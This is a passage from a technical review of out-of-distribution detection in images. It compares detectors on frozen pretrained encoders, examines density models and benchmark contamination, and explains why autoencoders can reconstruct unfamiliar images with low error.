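| ViT-B, trained on labels | 97.8% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 75.9% | – | – |
| DINO ViT-B | 96.1% | 94.2% | 89.5% | 81.9% | – | – |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 89.4% | – | – |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 98.4% | 98.3% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 99.0% | 98.6% | 92.3% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 88.7% | 88.2% |

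(The paper prints 98.9% for the first entry, but its nine individual results average 97.8%.)

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the detectors shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5 as the DINOv3 encoder gets larger. ReSCOPED leads only on ViT-B features. These are the most informative image results, because on most of the small-image pairs both detectors score too close to 100% to differ much.

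The gap also narrowed on text. With sentences from film reviews as ID and other kinds of text as OOD, Mahalanobis led ReSCOPED by 17.5 points on features from the smallest Qwen3 model, 5.8 on the next size up and 0.2 on the largest. On requests to a digital assistant, the two methods never differed by more than 0.6 points with Qwen3. With the older BERT model, ReSCOPED led by 2.4 points on the requests and trailed by 16.3 on the film reviews.

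Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. Most of their data fit this, but the trend with size is based on two model families with three sizes each, and encoders can't be ranked on a single scale. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis did better with DINOv2 than with the DINOv3 model of similar size, yet ReSCOPED trailed Mahalanobis by 5.8 points on DINOv2 and by only 0.4 on DINOv3. Larger encoders also did slightly worse on the easy task of detecting SVHN as OOD for CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis fell from 99.7% on ViT-S features to 98.3% on ViT-L features.

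The evidence that features matter is much stronger. On pixels, SCOPED scored 47.7% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing, while ReSCOPED scored 96.9% on DINOv3 ViT-L features. SCOPED also combines two noise levels and uses a different diffusion model, but those differences are unlikely to explain the 49-point gap.

ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on the same frozen encoder, DINOv3-L, when the sets were swapped so that CIFAR-100 was ID and CIFAR-10 was OOD. This is close to what Fort and colleagues achieved with fine-tuned models, and they had argued in 2021 that near-OOD detection at this level needs an encoder fine-tuned on labels. Järve and colleagues tried nine detectors on the same pair with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and the best reached 79.2%.

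### Differences between encoders

In comparisons across many encoders, results also vary more with the encoder than with the detector. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) measured FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as ID, averaged over OpenOOD's five OOD sets. Across twelve encoders, FPR95 ranged from 30.1% to 50.0% for nearest neighbours and from 25.0% to 53.0% for ViM. The two detectors' averages over the encoders were only about 2 points apart, at 40.1% and 38.2%. Ding and colleagues reported AUROCs for nine encoders. Diffusion likelihood's AUROC varied by 31 points across those encoders, while the three label-free scores differed by at most 6.5 points on any one encoder.

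The encoder that classifies best won't necessarily detect OOD images best. Janiak and colleagues found that encoders more than 10 points apart in accuracy often detected OOD images about equally well. They also found a quantity, calculated from labeled ID data alone, that tracks how well Mahalanobis scores detect OOD images. This quantity is the features' local intrinsic dimension multiplied by how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Lower values went with better detection.

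Encoders also differ in which feature directions carry the useful information. A few high-variance directions were enough for some encoders, but for a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, the Mahalanobis score did best when it used mainly low-variance directions. A residual score would suit that ViT but could fail on other encoders, which may be one reason no simple score is best in every case.

### Closely related classes

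The detector matters more when the unfamiliar classes are closely related to the familiar ones. In *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024) split the classes in datasets of bird species, flowers and food dishes in half, treating one half as ID and the other as OOD. They also used PatchCamelyon, with tumour-free tissue as ID. They kept the encoders frozen and used detectors that needed no labels.

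They argue that plain nearest neighbours ignores the shape of the data around each training vector. Suppose that near some training vector, ID images vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one feature and 0.1 in another. One new image differs from that vector by 0.5 in the first feature, and another differs by 0.5 in the second. Their nearest-neighbour distances are equal, but dividing the squared distances by the local variance gives 0.25 for the first image and 25 for the second, so the second is much more unusual.

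Their method finds the training vector ẑ closest to the new image, and then the 10 training vectors closest to ẑ. From these it calculates a local variance v̂_i around ẑ for each feature i. It also fits one Gaussian, with mean μ_i and variance v_i for each feature, to the whole training set. The score is the log density under this background Gaussian minus the log density under the local one:

score(z) = ½ Σ_i [(z_i − ẑ_i)²/v̂_i + log v̂_i] − ½ Σ_i [(z_i − μ_i)²/v_i + log v_i]

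A higher score means a less familiar image. Subtracting the second sum is meant to cancel features that are irrelevant to the class, such as brightness. If both Gaussians describe such a feature equally well, its terms disappear from the difference. The subtraction also lowers the score of images that are unusual overall. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) defends ratios of this kind as the principled score and argues that methods differ mainly in the second dataset they use. Ahmadian and colleagues use a coarser model of the first dataset instead of a second dataset, so their background Gaussian also cancels some relevant information. They expect this to do little harm when OOD images resemble ID images overall, but warn that plain nearest neighbours may work better when the two are very different.

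The table gives AUROCs for two encoders that both learned from ImageNet with DINO.

| Encoder | Detector | Birds | Flowers | Food | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Nearest neighbour | 66.0% | 80.3% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis distance to clusters | 63.7% | 81.6% | 59.1% | 68.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Locally adapted ratio | 71.3% | 91.8% | 66.4% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 57.4% | 82.6% | 62.5% | 61.0% |
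| ResNet-50 | Locally adapted ratio | 59.6% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 66.9% |

On the ViT features, the ratio beat nearest neighbours on all four tasks, by 3 to 18 points. k-NNN, which also adapts distances to the neighbourhood, came within 2 points of the ratio on every task except tumours, where it scored 74.9%. The local shape therefore seems to account for much of the gain. Removing either the local variances or the background Gaussian generally made the results worse, and either removal caused a fairly large drop on tumours.

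Switching from the ResNet to the ViT raised the ratio's AUROC by 5 to 13 points. The AUROC of nearest neighbours rose by 9 points on birds and about 1 on food and tumours, but fell by 2 on flowers. The ViT features thus contained information about novelty that nearest neighbours, the simplest score, could not use. In cases like this, it makes little sense to credit the encoder or the detector alone.

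The tumour task allows a rough comparison of the encoder and the density model. On DINO features, all three of Ding and colleagues' scores reached about 61%, and an encoder trained on tissue images raised them to about 89%. The locally adapted ratio reached 80.2% on DINO features, so a better detector gave about two thirds of the improvement that the specialised encoder did.

Adapting the encoder also shrinks the detector's advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues continued DINO training on the ID images, without labels, and tested one split of each dataset. The average score for nearest neighbours rose from 68.1% to 78.8%, and the average for the ratio rose from 78.8% to 81.5%, which reduced the gap from 10.7 points to 2.7. On birds, though, the ratio's score fell from 80.8% to 76.5%.

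These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Ahmadian and colleagues chose every method's settings to maximise the average AUROC on the test images. The ratio also had high error rates, with an FPR95 of 31% on flowers and between 64% and 87% on the other tasks. On birds, nearest neighbours did slightly better than the ratio.

### Does a better density estimate detect better?

Results conflict on whether fitting the ID features more closely improves detection. Ding and colleagues found that a closer fit helped for diffusion models on DINOv2 features. Cook and colleagues found that a normalizing flow detected OOD images best after one epoch, then got worse while its held-out likelihood was still improving. Järve and colleagues found that a diffusion model beat simpler density models on CIFAR features but lost to a Gaussian on ImageNet-200.

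*MATCH* (2026), a method for finding defects in manufactured objects, provides some evidence for both answers. Its model, a relative of diffusion models, fitted pretrained features much better than a RealNVP flow did (1.83 versus 160.5 bits per dimension) and also detected defects better. But the flow still beat some of the other methods in the comparison despite its extremely poor fit.

The findings would be compatible if detection improves with the fit at first and later declines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports this pattern. The models with the lowest held-out likelihood detected poorly, but AUROC eventually fell as likelihood kept improving. Ding and colleagues' models may have been in the range where a better fit still helps detection. Cook and colleagues took their first measurement after a full pass through the training set, so they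 could have missed the initial improvement.

AUROC can decline during training even without overfitting, because the best density model isn't always the best detector for a given OOD set. Suppose a single feature follows a standard Gaussian over ID images and a Gaussian centred on 2, with the same spread, over OOD images. The true ID density ranks images by their distance from 0 and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower density to larger values and gives 92.1%. Its advantage is luck, because its AUROC would be only 7.9% if the OOD images were centred on −2. A peak in AUROC on one OOD set may be luck of the same kind, and Cook and colleagues' training curve covers only SVHN.

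Several differences in design could also explain the disagreement. Cook and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1, which lets a flow raise its likelihood without getting better at separating ID from OOD vectors. More generally, likelihood depends on fine detail that may have nothing to do with what an image shows. Barkley and colleagues varied the noise level across all 59 pairings and found that ReSCOPED worked best over a broad middle range. With less noise it responded to fine variation in the features, and with more noise the useful structure disappeared. Exact likelihood doesn't smooth out this fine variation, which fits Järve and colleagues' finding that the end point of the diffusion path separated images earlier in training than the full likelihood did.

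The encoder's training images may also matter. Cook's and Järve's groups both used ResNet-18s trained with labels on the same images they then used to train the density model. A classifier tends to produce tidier features for images it was trained on, so a density model that fits those features closely may assign slightly lower likelihoods to new ID images. DINOv2 was trained without labels on a far larger collection, which should reduce this problem. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but both groups saw the likelihoods of training and test images diverge.

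Some of the apparent difference between density models may come from how researchers prepare the features. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD images, Järve and colleagues' kernel density estimate, which adds up a narrow Gaussian around every training vector, scored 50.7%. With such narrow kernels in 512 dimensions, the closest training vector dominates the sum, so the estimate ranks images almost as a nearest-neighbour detector would. Yet the nearest-neighbour detector scored 81.6%. A likely reason is that it scales each vector to length 1, while the density models used features rescaled to equal variance. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that rescaling ResNet-50 features to equal variance lowered the nearest-neighbour score by about 6 points.

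### An experiment to settle the dispute

Researchers could separate these explanations by fitting a Gaussian, a flow and a diffusion model to the same vectors. They would need at least two encoders, such as DINOv2 and a ResNet-18 trained on half of the ID images, and would normalize the features both by length and by variance. For the ResNet, they would train one set of density models on the half used to train the encoder and another on the other half. They would save each model every few hundred updates, from the start of training until well after held-out likelihood peaks, and measure each checkpoint's AUROC on several near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

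If AUROC rose and then fell as likelihood increased for every model, the earlier studies probably observed different parts of the same curve. If a flow's AUROC declined while a diffusion model's kept improving on the same vectors, that would suggest the type of model was responsible. If the decline vanished when the density model was trained on images new to the encoder, the overlap in training images would be the cause. Repeating the runs with a little noise added to the features would show how much fine detail harms detection. At 12 minutes per run, the time Ding and colleagues' diffusion model needed, 300 runs would take only two and a half days.

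## Which unfamiliar images do pretrained features miss?

A density model fitted to pretrained features gives two images the same score if the encoder maps them to the same feature vector, whether the model is a Gaussian, a flow or a diffusion model. Pooled features barely change when an object moves. This removes a shortcut that misleads pixel models, but it also makes an object in an impossible place hard to detect.

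### Different images with the same features

Suppose an encoder has two channels, one for eyes and one for mouths, and each produces a 2 by 2 map. For a photograph of a face, the eye map has ones in the top row and zeros in the bottom row, and the mouth map has the reverse. Pooling replaces each map with its mean, so the features are (0.5, 0.5). Swapping the top and bottom halves of the photograph puts the mouth above the eyes and swaps the rows of both maps. The features are still (0.5, 0.5), so no density fitted to them can flag the altered picture without also flagging the original.

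Real encoders usually shrink a change rather than remove it completely, and a density score can then miss a change that is still present in the features. Suppose 768 independent features each follow a standard Gaussian over the ID images, and a slight blur raises each feature by 0.1. A detector designed for this direction of change could sum the features and reach an AUROC of 97.5%. The ID density depends only on the distance from the centre, which hardly changes, so scoring images by density gives an AUROC of about 55%.

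### Measuring an encoder's sensitivity

Bhuyan proposes two ways to find an encoder's weak spots before any OOD image is available, and tests them on CLIP (an encoder trained to match images with captions), DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. For each encoder, Bhuyan trains two diffusion models on the ID features, one on the original values and one on values rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Bhuyan then computes exact log-likelihoods with the probability-flow equation.

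The first diagnostic is the share of the variation in ID log-likelihoods that class labels explain:

η² = SS_between / SS_total

SS_total is the sum of squared differences between each image's log-likelihood and the overall mean. SS_between is the same sum with each log-likelihood replaced by the mean for its class. If two cats have log-likelihoods of 10 and 12 and two trucks have 20 and 22, SS_total is 104 and SS_between is 100, so η² is 100/104, or about 0.96. Bhuyan expects a high η² to mean that the detector is sensitive to semantic shift, because the density then reflects differences between classes. Computing η² requires labels for the ID images, although the detector does not.

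The second diagnostic, Δμ, is the mean log-likelihood of clean ID images minus the mean for the same images after slight blurring and added noise. A large value indicates sensitivity to covariate shift. The table compares both diagnostics with AUROCs when CIFAR-10 is ID. CIFAR-10C consists of CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption.

| Features | η² | Δμ | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
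| CLIP, rescaled | 0.096 | 282 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| CLIP, original | 0.133 | 180 | 97.5% | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| DINOv2, rescaled | 0.243 | 81 | 85.9% | 96.3% | 56.8% |
| DINOv2, original | 0.154 | 93 | 86.8% | 96.4% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, rescaled | 0.109 | 4,171 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-50, original | 0.071 | 691 | 73.7% | 69.7% | 92.6% |

DINOv2 is best at recognising new classes and close to chance on corrupted images, while ResNet-50 is the reverse. Δμ ranks the six models in the same order as their results on CIFAR-10C, and η² has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the results on CIFAR-100. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since the six models share three encoders and CIFAR-10C itself contains blur and noise. Bhuyan warns that the probe may not predict sensitivity to weather or sensor faults and advises developers to use the corruptions they expect. A further suggestion,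 that a low η² predicts sensitivity to a change of domain such as SVHN, does not fit the table, because the model with the lowest η² did worst on SVHN.

Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's failure on corrupted images to invariance, but the nearest-neighbour score reached 86.7% on the same features. The features must therefore retain much of the evidence of corruption, which the diffusion likelihood fails to use. Even so, the nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 75%, far too high for a useful detector.

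### Combining several encoders

A developer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can run several encoders at once. Bhuyan's method, EncMin2L, uses three encoders, each with two diffusion models. It first converts each log-likelihood to a p-value, the share of held-out ID images that score no higher. Over ID images, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each encoder, the method keeps the smaller of the two p-values. The smaller value is low by chance more often than either one alone (if they were independent, it would fall below 0.05 for 9.75% of ID images), so the method converts it again, using the same held-out images, to restore the even spread. It then takes the smallest value over the three encoders, which is Tippett's method for combining statistical tests and flags an image if any one test gives strong enough evidence.

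Suppose a noisy photograph gets values of 0.40 from CLIP, 0.70 from DINOv2 and 0.004 from ResNet-50. If the encoders were independent, a threshold of about 0.017 on the smallest value would flag 5% of ID images, since 1 − 0.983³ is about 0.05. The photograph's smallest value, 0.004, is below this threshold, so the detector flags it. Averaging the three values would give 0.37 and miss the photograph. The drawback of using the smallest value is that the threshold must be stricter than the 0.05 a single encoder would use. If one encoder gives an image a value of 0.03 and the others give it high values, that encoder alone would flag the image but the combination would not.

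Bhuyan proves that, at the same threshold, the combination catches at least as many OOD images as any single encoder. But it also flags more ID images, so the proof does not guarantee a higher AUROC. The results, again with CIFAR-10 as ID, show both the benefit and the drawback.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncMin2L | 95.1% | 94.2% | 96.3% |
| Without CLIP | 82.9% | 94.8% | 96.1% |
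| Without DINOv2 | 95.8% | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Without ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| One diffusion model on all three encoders' features | 92.7% | 89.5% | 97.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 93.0% | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 97.8% | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 77.5% | 93.6% |

EncMin2L is the only detector above 94% in every column, and its six diffusion models have less than half as many parameters as the single joint model. On each OOD set, however, it scores about 2 to 3 points below the best single encoder. Removing an encoder lowers the score by 11 to 13 points on the shift that encoder covers. The comparison doesn't include nearest-neighbour scores combined in the same way. These scores do well separately, so combining them might make the diffusion models unnecessary.

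With CIFAR-100 as ID, EncMin2L scored 89.2% against CIFAR-10 but only 80.6% against SVHN, where CLIP's rescaled features alone scored 90.3%. The diffusion models on rescaled DINOv2 and ResNet-50 features scored 64% and 52% against SVHN. An encoder that performs close to chance gives low p-values to ID and OOD images about equally often, so including it adds false alarms that weaken CLIP's evidence.

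Whether a detector should flag corrupted images depends on its purpose. OpenOOD version 1.5 counts a blurred photo of a dog as ID, so ResNet-50's sensitivity to corruption would cause errors by that standard. An operator who wants to know when a camera lens is dirty would want blurred photos flagged.

### Can pixel models detect covariate shift?

If encoders discard fine detail, a model of the pixels might detect noise and blur better. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* because they see encoders as essentially low-pass filters, which keep broad shapes and weaken fine detail. Their model, CovariateFlow, splits an image x into a blurred version x_L and the remaining detail x_H = x − x_L. A normalizing flow then learns log p(x_H | x_L), the log-likelihood of the detail given the blurred image.

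The score combines this log-likelihood, L, with the length G of its gradient with respect to the image, which serves as a measure of typicality:

score = |L − μ_L|/σ_L + |G − μ_G|/σ_G

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from the training images. Because of the absolute values, unusually high and unusually low likelihoods both count as suspicious. Viviers and colleagues trained each model on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones at five levels of severity. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all corruptions and severity levels.

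| Model and score | CIFAR-10C | ImageNet-200-C |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| Glow, gradient length | 41.6% | 51.0% |
| Glow, combined score | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| CovariateFlow, combined score | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction | 67.5% | 62.9% |

Likelihood detected noise well but was also high for blurred images, as the smoothness explanation predicts. Gradient length detected blur well but noise poorly, so combining the two helped. On CIFAR-10C, CovariateFlow's combined score rose from 65.9% for the mildest corruptions to 81.7% for the most severe, and its average FPR95 was 62%. These generative models can detect covariate shift, but not reliably.

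CovariateFlow also did much worse than a density model on some pretrained features. Bhuyan's diffusion model on ResNet-50 features reached 98.1% on CIFAR-10C. The tests differ somewhat, because Viviers and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption instead of 15, and the severities may differ too. But CovariateFlow stayed well below 98% even on the most severe corruptions, so the argument that encoders filter out the evidence seems too general, and it describes DINOv2 better than ResNet-50.

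### Stains and scanners in pathology

Covariate shift is a practical problem in digital pathology because laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners. In 2025, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared features from foundation models (large, broadly pretrained encoders) with reconstruction methods in this field. They ask in their paper's title whether foundation models "bring the end to reconstruction-based approaches". *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) cites their paper.

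Findings on tissue images would apply only partly to photographs. One weakness of reconstruction probably affects both. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* notes that pixel-wise errors are too sensitive to edges and background and miss differences in meaning. Feature quality is less transferable. Ding and colleagues found that an encoder trained on tissue detected tumours far better than one trained on photographs, so success in pathology may depend on a specialised encoder.

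Pathology encoders are also only partly invariant to differences between medical centres. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify the medical centre from the features of a small patch of tissue. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the classifier succeeded on most patches with every encoder. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* found that even the best of seven models lost 6 to 10% in accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. A density model fitted to one hospital's slides might therefore flag healthy tissue from another hospital.

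### Close relatives and blank images

For natural photographs, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced NINCO, gives the most detailed record of missed images. It reports FPR95 for each of NINCO's 64 classes, with ImageNet-1K as ID. The paper's best detector used Mahalanobis distance on the features of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. It accepted as ID 98% of Galápagos fur seals (confused with sea lions), 91% of cat-faced spiders (confused with barn spiders), 84% of doughnuts (confused with bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (confused with burritos).

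People also find the fur seals hard to tell from sea lions, but the encoder can in principle separate them. A ViT classifier for ImageNet-21K labels 92% of the same pictures as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. Pretraining on a class therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as unfamiliar. The difference between the two animals may be small compared with the variation among ID images, in which case a distance fitted to those images would give it little weight.

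Some detectors fail on images that no person would confuse with ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it and ViM each failed several sets with at least 21 of the 26 models. With a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With the same encoder, a score based on cosine similarity accepted none of them. One possible reason is that blank images have short feature vectors, which tend to have small Mahalanobis distances, whereas cosine similarity depends only on direction.

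### ID objects in OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues also inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and counted those that contained an object from an ImageNet-1K class. Some sets include whole classes that overlap with ImageNet's. For example, Places has images of hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images contain an ID object by accident, such as a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes.

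| OOD set | Images with an ID object | Highest AUROC if they score like ID images |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 99% |

The last column follows from the definition of AUROC. If a share c of the OOD images scores just like ID images, and the detector ranks all the others correctly, the AUROC is (1 − c) + c/2, or 1 − c/2.

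Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that contamination makes detectors look worse than they are and penalises the better ones most. A strong classifier that recognises oranges in the background scores the image as familiar, and the benchmark counts this as a mistake. A weaker classifier that misses the oranges gets credit for flagging the image as unfamiliar. When they removed the contaminated images from Places, the FPR95 of a ViT with Mahalanobis distance fell by 26 points, compared with 20 points for the highest class probability.

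Contamination can also inflate a detector's score. Cook and colleagues' flow on ResNet-50 features scored 98.2% on Textures, well above the 87% in the table. If their copy contained a similar share of ID objects, the flow must have scored most of those images as unfamiliar too. It was probably responding more to the close-up, repetitive look of the pictures than to their content. That helps it detect unusual-looking images, but the high score is then only weak evidence that it can recognise new objects.

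NINCO avoids the problem because its creators checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. Barkley and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on both NINCO and SSB-hard, with ImageNet-200 as ID. With the small DINOv3 encoder, the scores were almost equal (70.0% on NINCO and 71.4% on SSB-hard), but with the large one, the NINCO score was higher (90.8% and 86.5%). Contamination in SSB-hard would produce this pattern if it limited the scores of stronger encoders. It can explain only part of the gap, though, because ImageNet-200 has fewer classes, so fewer SSB-hard images contain an object from one of them.

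### Resizing and tuning

Resizing can give a detector an unintended clue, because enlarged CIFAR-10 images are blurry and the OOD photographs may be sharper. Barkley and colleagues first shrank all the small-image sets to the same resolution. They report no results without this step, so the size of the effect is unknown. Sharpness can't explain every high score, though, because Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 features still separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 100% after the shrinking. Bhuyan's near-perfect results on Textures and CelebA are harder to interpret unless the sharper images were shrunk the same way.

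Choosing settings with OOD images can also inflate reported results, sometimes by a lot. In Zisselman and Tamar's experiment, using real LSUN images this way raised the Gaussian detector's score by 32 points. Barkley and colleagues made much more limited use of OOD data, choosing ReSCOPED's noise level on one pair of datasets, SVHN and CelebA, and keeping it for every other task. Since a broad range of noise levels worked about equally well, this choice probably had little effect on the results.

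### Pretraining on the OOD classes

An encoder that was trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes might have an unfair advantage. To test for this, Bitterwolf and colleagues divided NINCO's classes into those that also occur in ImageNet-21K and those that don't. The table gives the mean FPR95 (lower is better) for Mahalanobis distance.

| Encoder | Training data | Classes not in ImageNet-21K | Classes in ImageNet-21K |
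|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K only | 56.6% | 60.6% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 31.7% | 26.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1K only | 59.3% | 66.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 31.0% | 52.6% |

If pretraining helped mainly because of the overlap, the improvement would be larger for the classes in ImageNet-21K than for the others. The ViT did improve more on those classes, by 34 points compared with 25, but the ConvNeXt improved less, by 14 points compared with 28. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference overall, though they advise caution because the groups differ in difficulty and size (9 classes and 55). Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to come from better features in general. The test is less informative about encoders such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, because their much larger collections have no class labels that would reveal the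 overlap.

Barkley and colleagues' case for frozen encoders suggests a reply to the whole objection. They ask whether the model a user already runs for another task can also detect OOD inputs well enough. That user already has the benefit of the encoder's broad pretraining, so a benchmark that excluded it would underestimate how well the detector works for them. This is a good reply when the unfamiliar inputs are everyday photographs. It is much weaker for a new type of scanner or an object that didn't exist when the encoder was trained, because success on classes in the encoder's training data is little evidence that the detector will work on these inputs.

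The difference is also harder to measure with newer encoders. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, observe that existing tests saturate easily with foundation models, and they propose a harder benchmark. A direct measurement would train the same encoder twice on a large collection, once with the OOD classes included and once with those images replaced by the same number of others. The difference in AUROC would show how much of the detector's success depends on the encoder having seen the OOD classes.

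## Why can an autoencoder reconstruct images unlike its training data?

The second remedy changes how models that reconstruct their input are trained, and it needs no pretrained encoder. Ordinary training leaves the reconstruction error unreliable as an OOD score. The score depends on the assumption that a model trained only on ID images reconstructs them better than OOD images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for OOD detection in reinforcement learning, cites early evidence for this assumption from Sakurada and Yairi (2014). In *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022), an autoencoder trained on MNIST digits reconstructed 10,000 test digits and one picture of a shoe, and the shoe had the largest error.

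Nothing in the training loss guarantees that the assumption holds, because the loss doesn't depend on the error on images outside the training set.

### A linear example

Suppose the training data are points in the plane, scattered evenly and closely around the diagonal between (0.8, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2). A linear autoencoder compresses each point to one number and rebuilds both coordinates from it. Its training error is lowest when it stores the average, c = (x1 + x2)/2, and outputs (c, c). It then turns the training point (1, 1.1) into (1.05, 1.05), with a squared error of 0.005. It turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), and the error of 2 correctly marks that point as unlike the training data. But it reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error, even though that point is much farther from the training data.

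The reconstruction error depends only on a point's distance from the diagonal, not on its position along it. It equals the square of the residual score with one direction kept. Mahalanobis distance would flag (100, 100) because it also includes deviations along the diagonal.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this happens in any number of dimensions. Let x be a data point, written as a row with the training mean subtracted. A linear autoencoder with a code of d numbers, trained to the optimum, rebuilds x as xVVᵀ, where the d columns of V are the directions in which the training data vary most. Now choose any d numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, the autoencoder returns:

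aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero however large the numbers in c are, so a can lie as far from the training data as one likes.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most image autoencoders use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the diagonal example, a ReLU unit that computes the average is active for every training point and stays active up to (100, 100), so the result is the same. Bouman and Heskes argue that larger networks can behave similarly. Far enough beyond the training data, units stop switching on or off, and the network becomes linear. It may reconstruct some distant points well, but not all of them, because the encoder and decoder may not match in that region.

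In tests on small two-dimensional datasets, ReLU autoencoders that compressed each point to a single number reconstructed some regions well outside the training data almost perfectly. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly prevented this. But when the data formed two clusters, a sigmoid autoencoder still reconstructed points between them too well.

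Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the code space for low reconstruction errors and decoded a point far from the codes of the training images. The decoded image resembled none of the three digits, but the autoencoder reconstructed it with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on a training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, while its error on every training image was at least 1.61. A two-number code is far too small to copy arbitrary images, so an autoencoder can fail in this way without having learned to copy everything.

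The experiment proves that such images exist but gives little evidence of how often a detector would receive one, because the researchers searched for them and generated them with the decoder itself, and the tiny code made the training images unusually hard to reconstruct. The failures also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and some regions of low error disappeared after one epoch and returned after the next. This instability is a problem because a developer with only ID images can't tell whether a particular network has such a region.

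### Why simple images are easy to rebuild

Ordinary image sets cause failures without any search. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, measured these AUROCs for a standard autoencoder:

| ID set | Uniform grey images | SVHN | CelebA | Fashion-MNIST | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 17.5% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.5% | 10.2% | 32.5% | 91.5% | 100% |

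All photographs contain smooth patches, so an autoencoder trained on photographs learns to produce them. It can then reconstruct an image made up mostly of smooth patches with little error, even if the image is unlike its training data. A uniform grey image is especially easy because one number is enough to describe it. A photograph of a dog contains fur, edges and background, and any detail that doesn't fit into the autoencoder's short code adds to the error. Noise leaves a large error because no short code can describe it.

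Autoencoders therefore fail in the same direction as density models of pixels. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, found that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.2% against SVHN, while one trained on SVHN scored 99.4% against CIFAR-10. Reconstruction can work well when the sets are less lopsided. Their plain autoencoder scored between 89% and 100% on six kinds of medical scan, with each kind in turn as ID and the other five as OOD.

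Better training can't remove the problem, because even a perfect model can have it. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove this for models that rebuild an image by removing noise. Consider the denoiser with the lowest possible average error on ID data. Its mean error on OOD data minus its mean error on ID data is:

gap = (U_OOD − U_ID) + M

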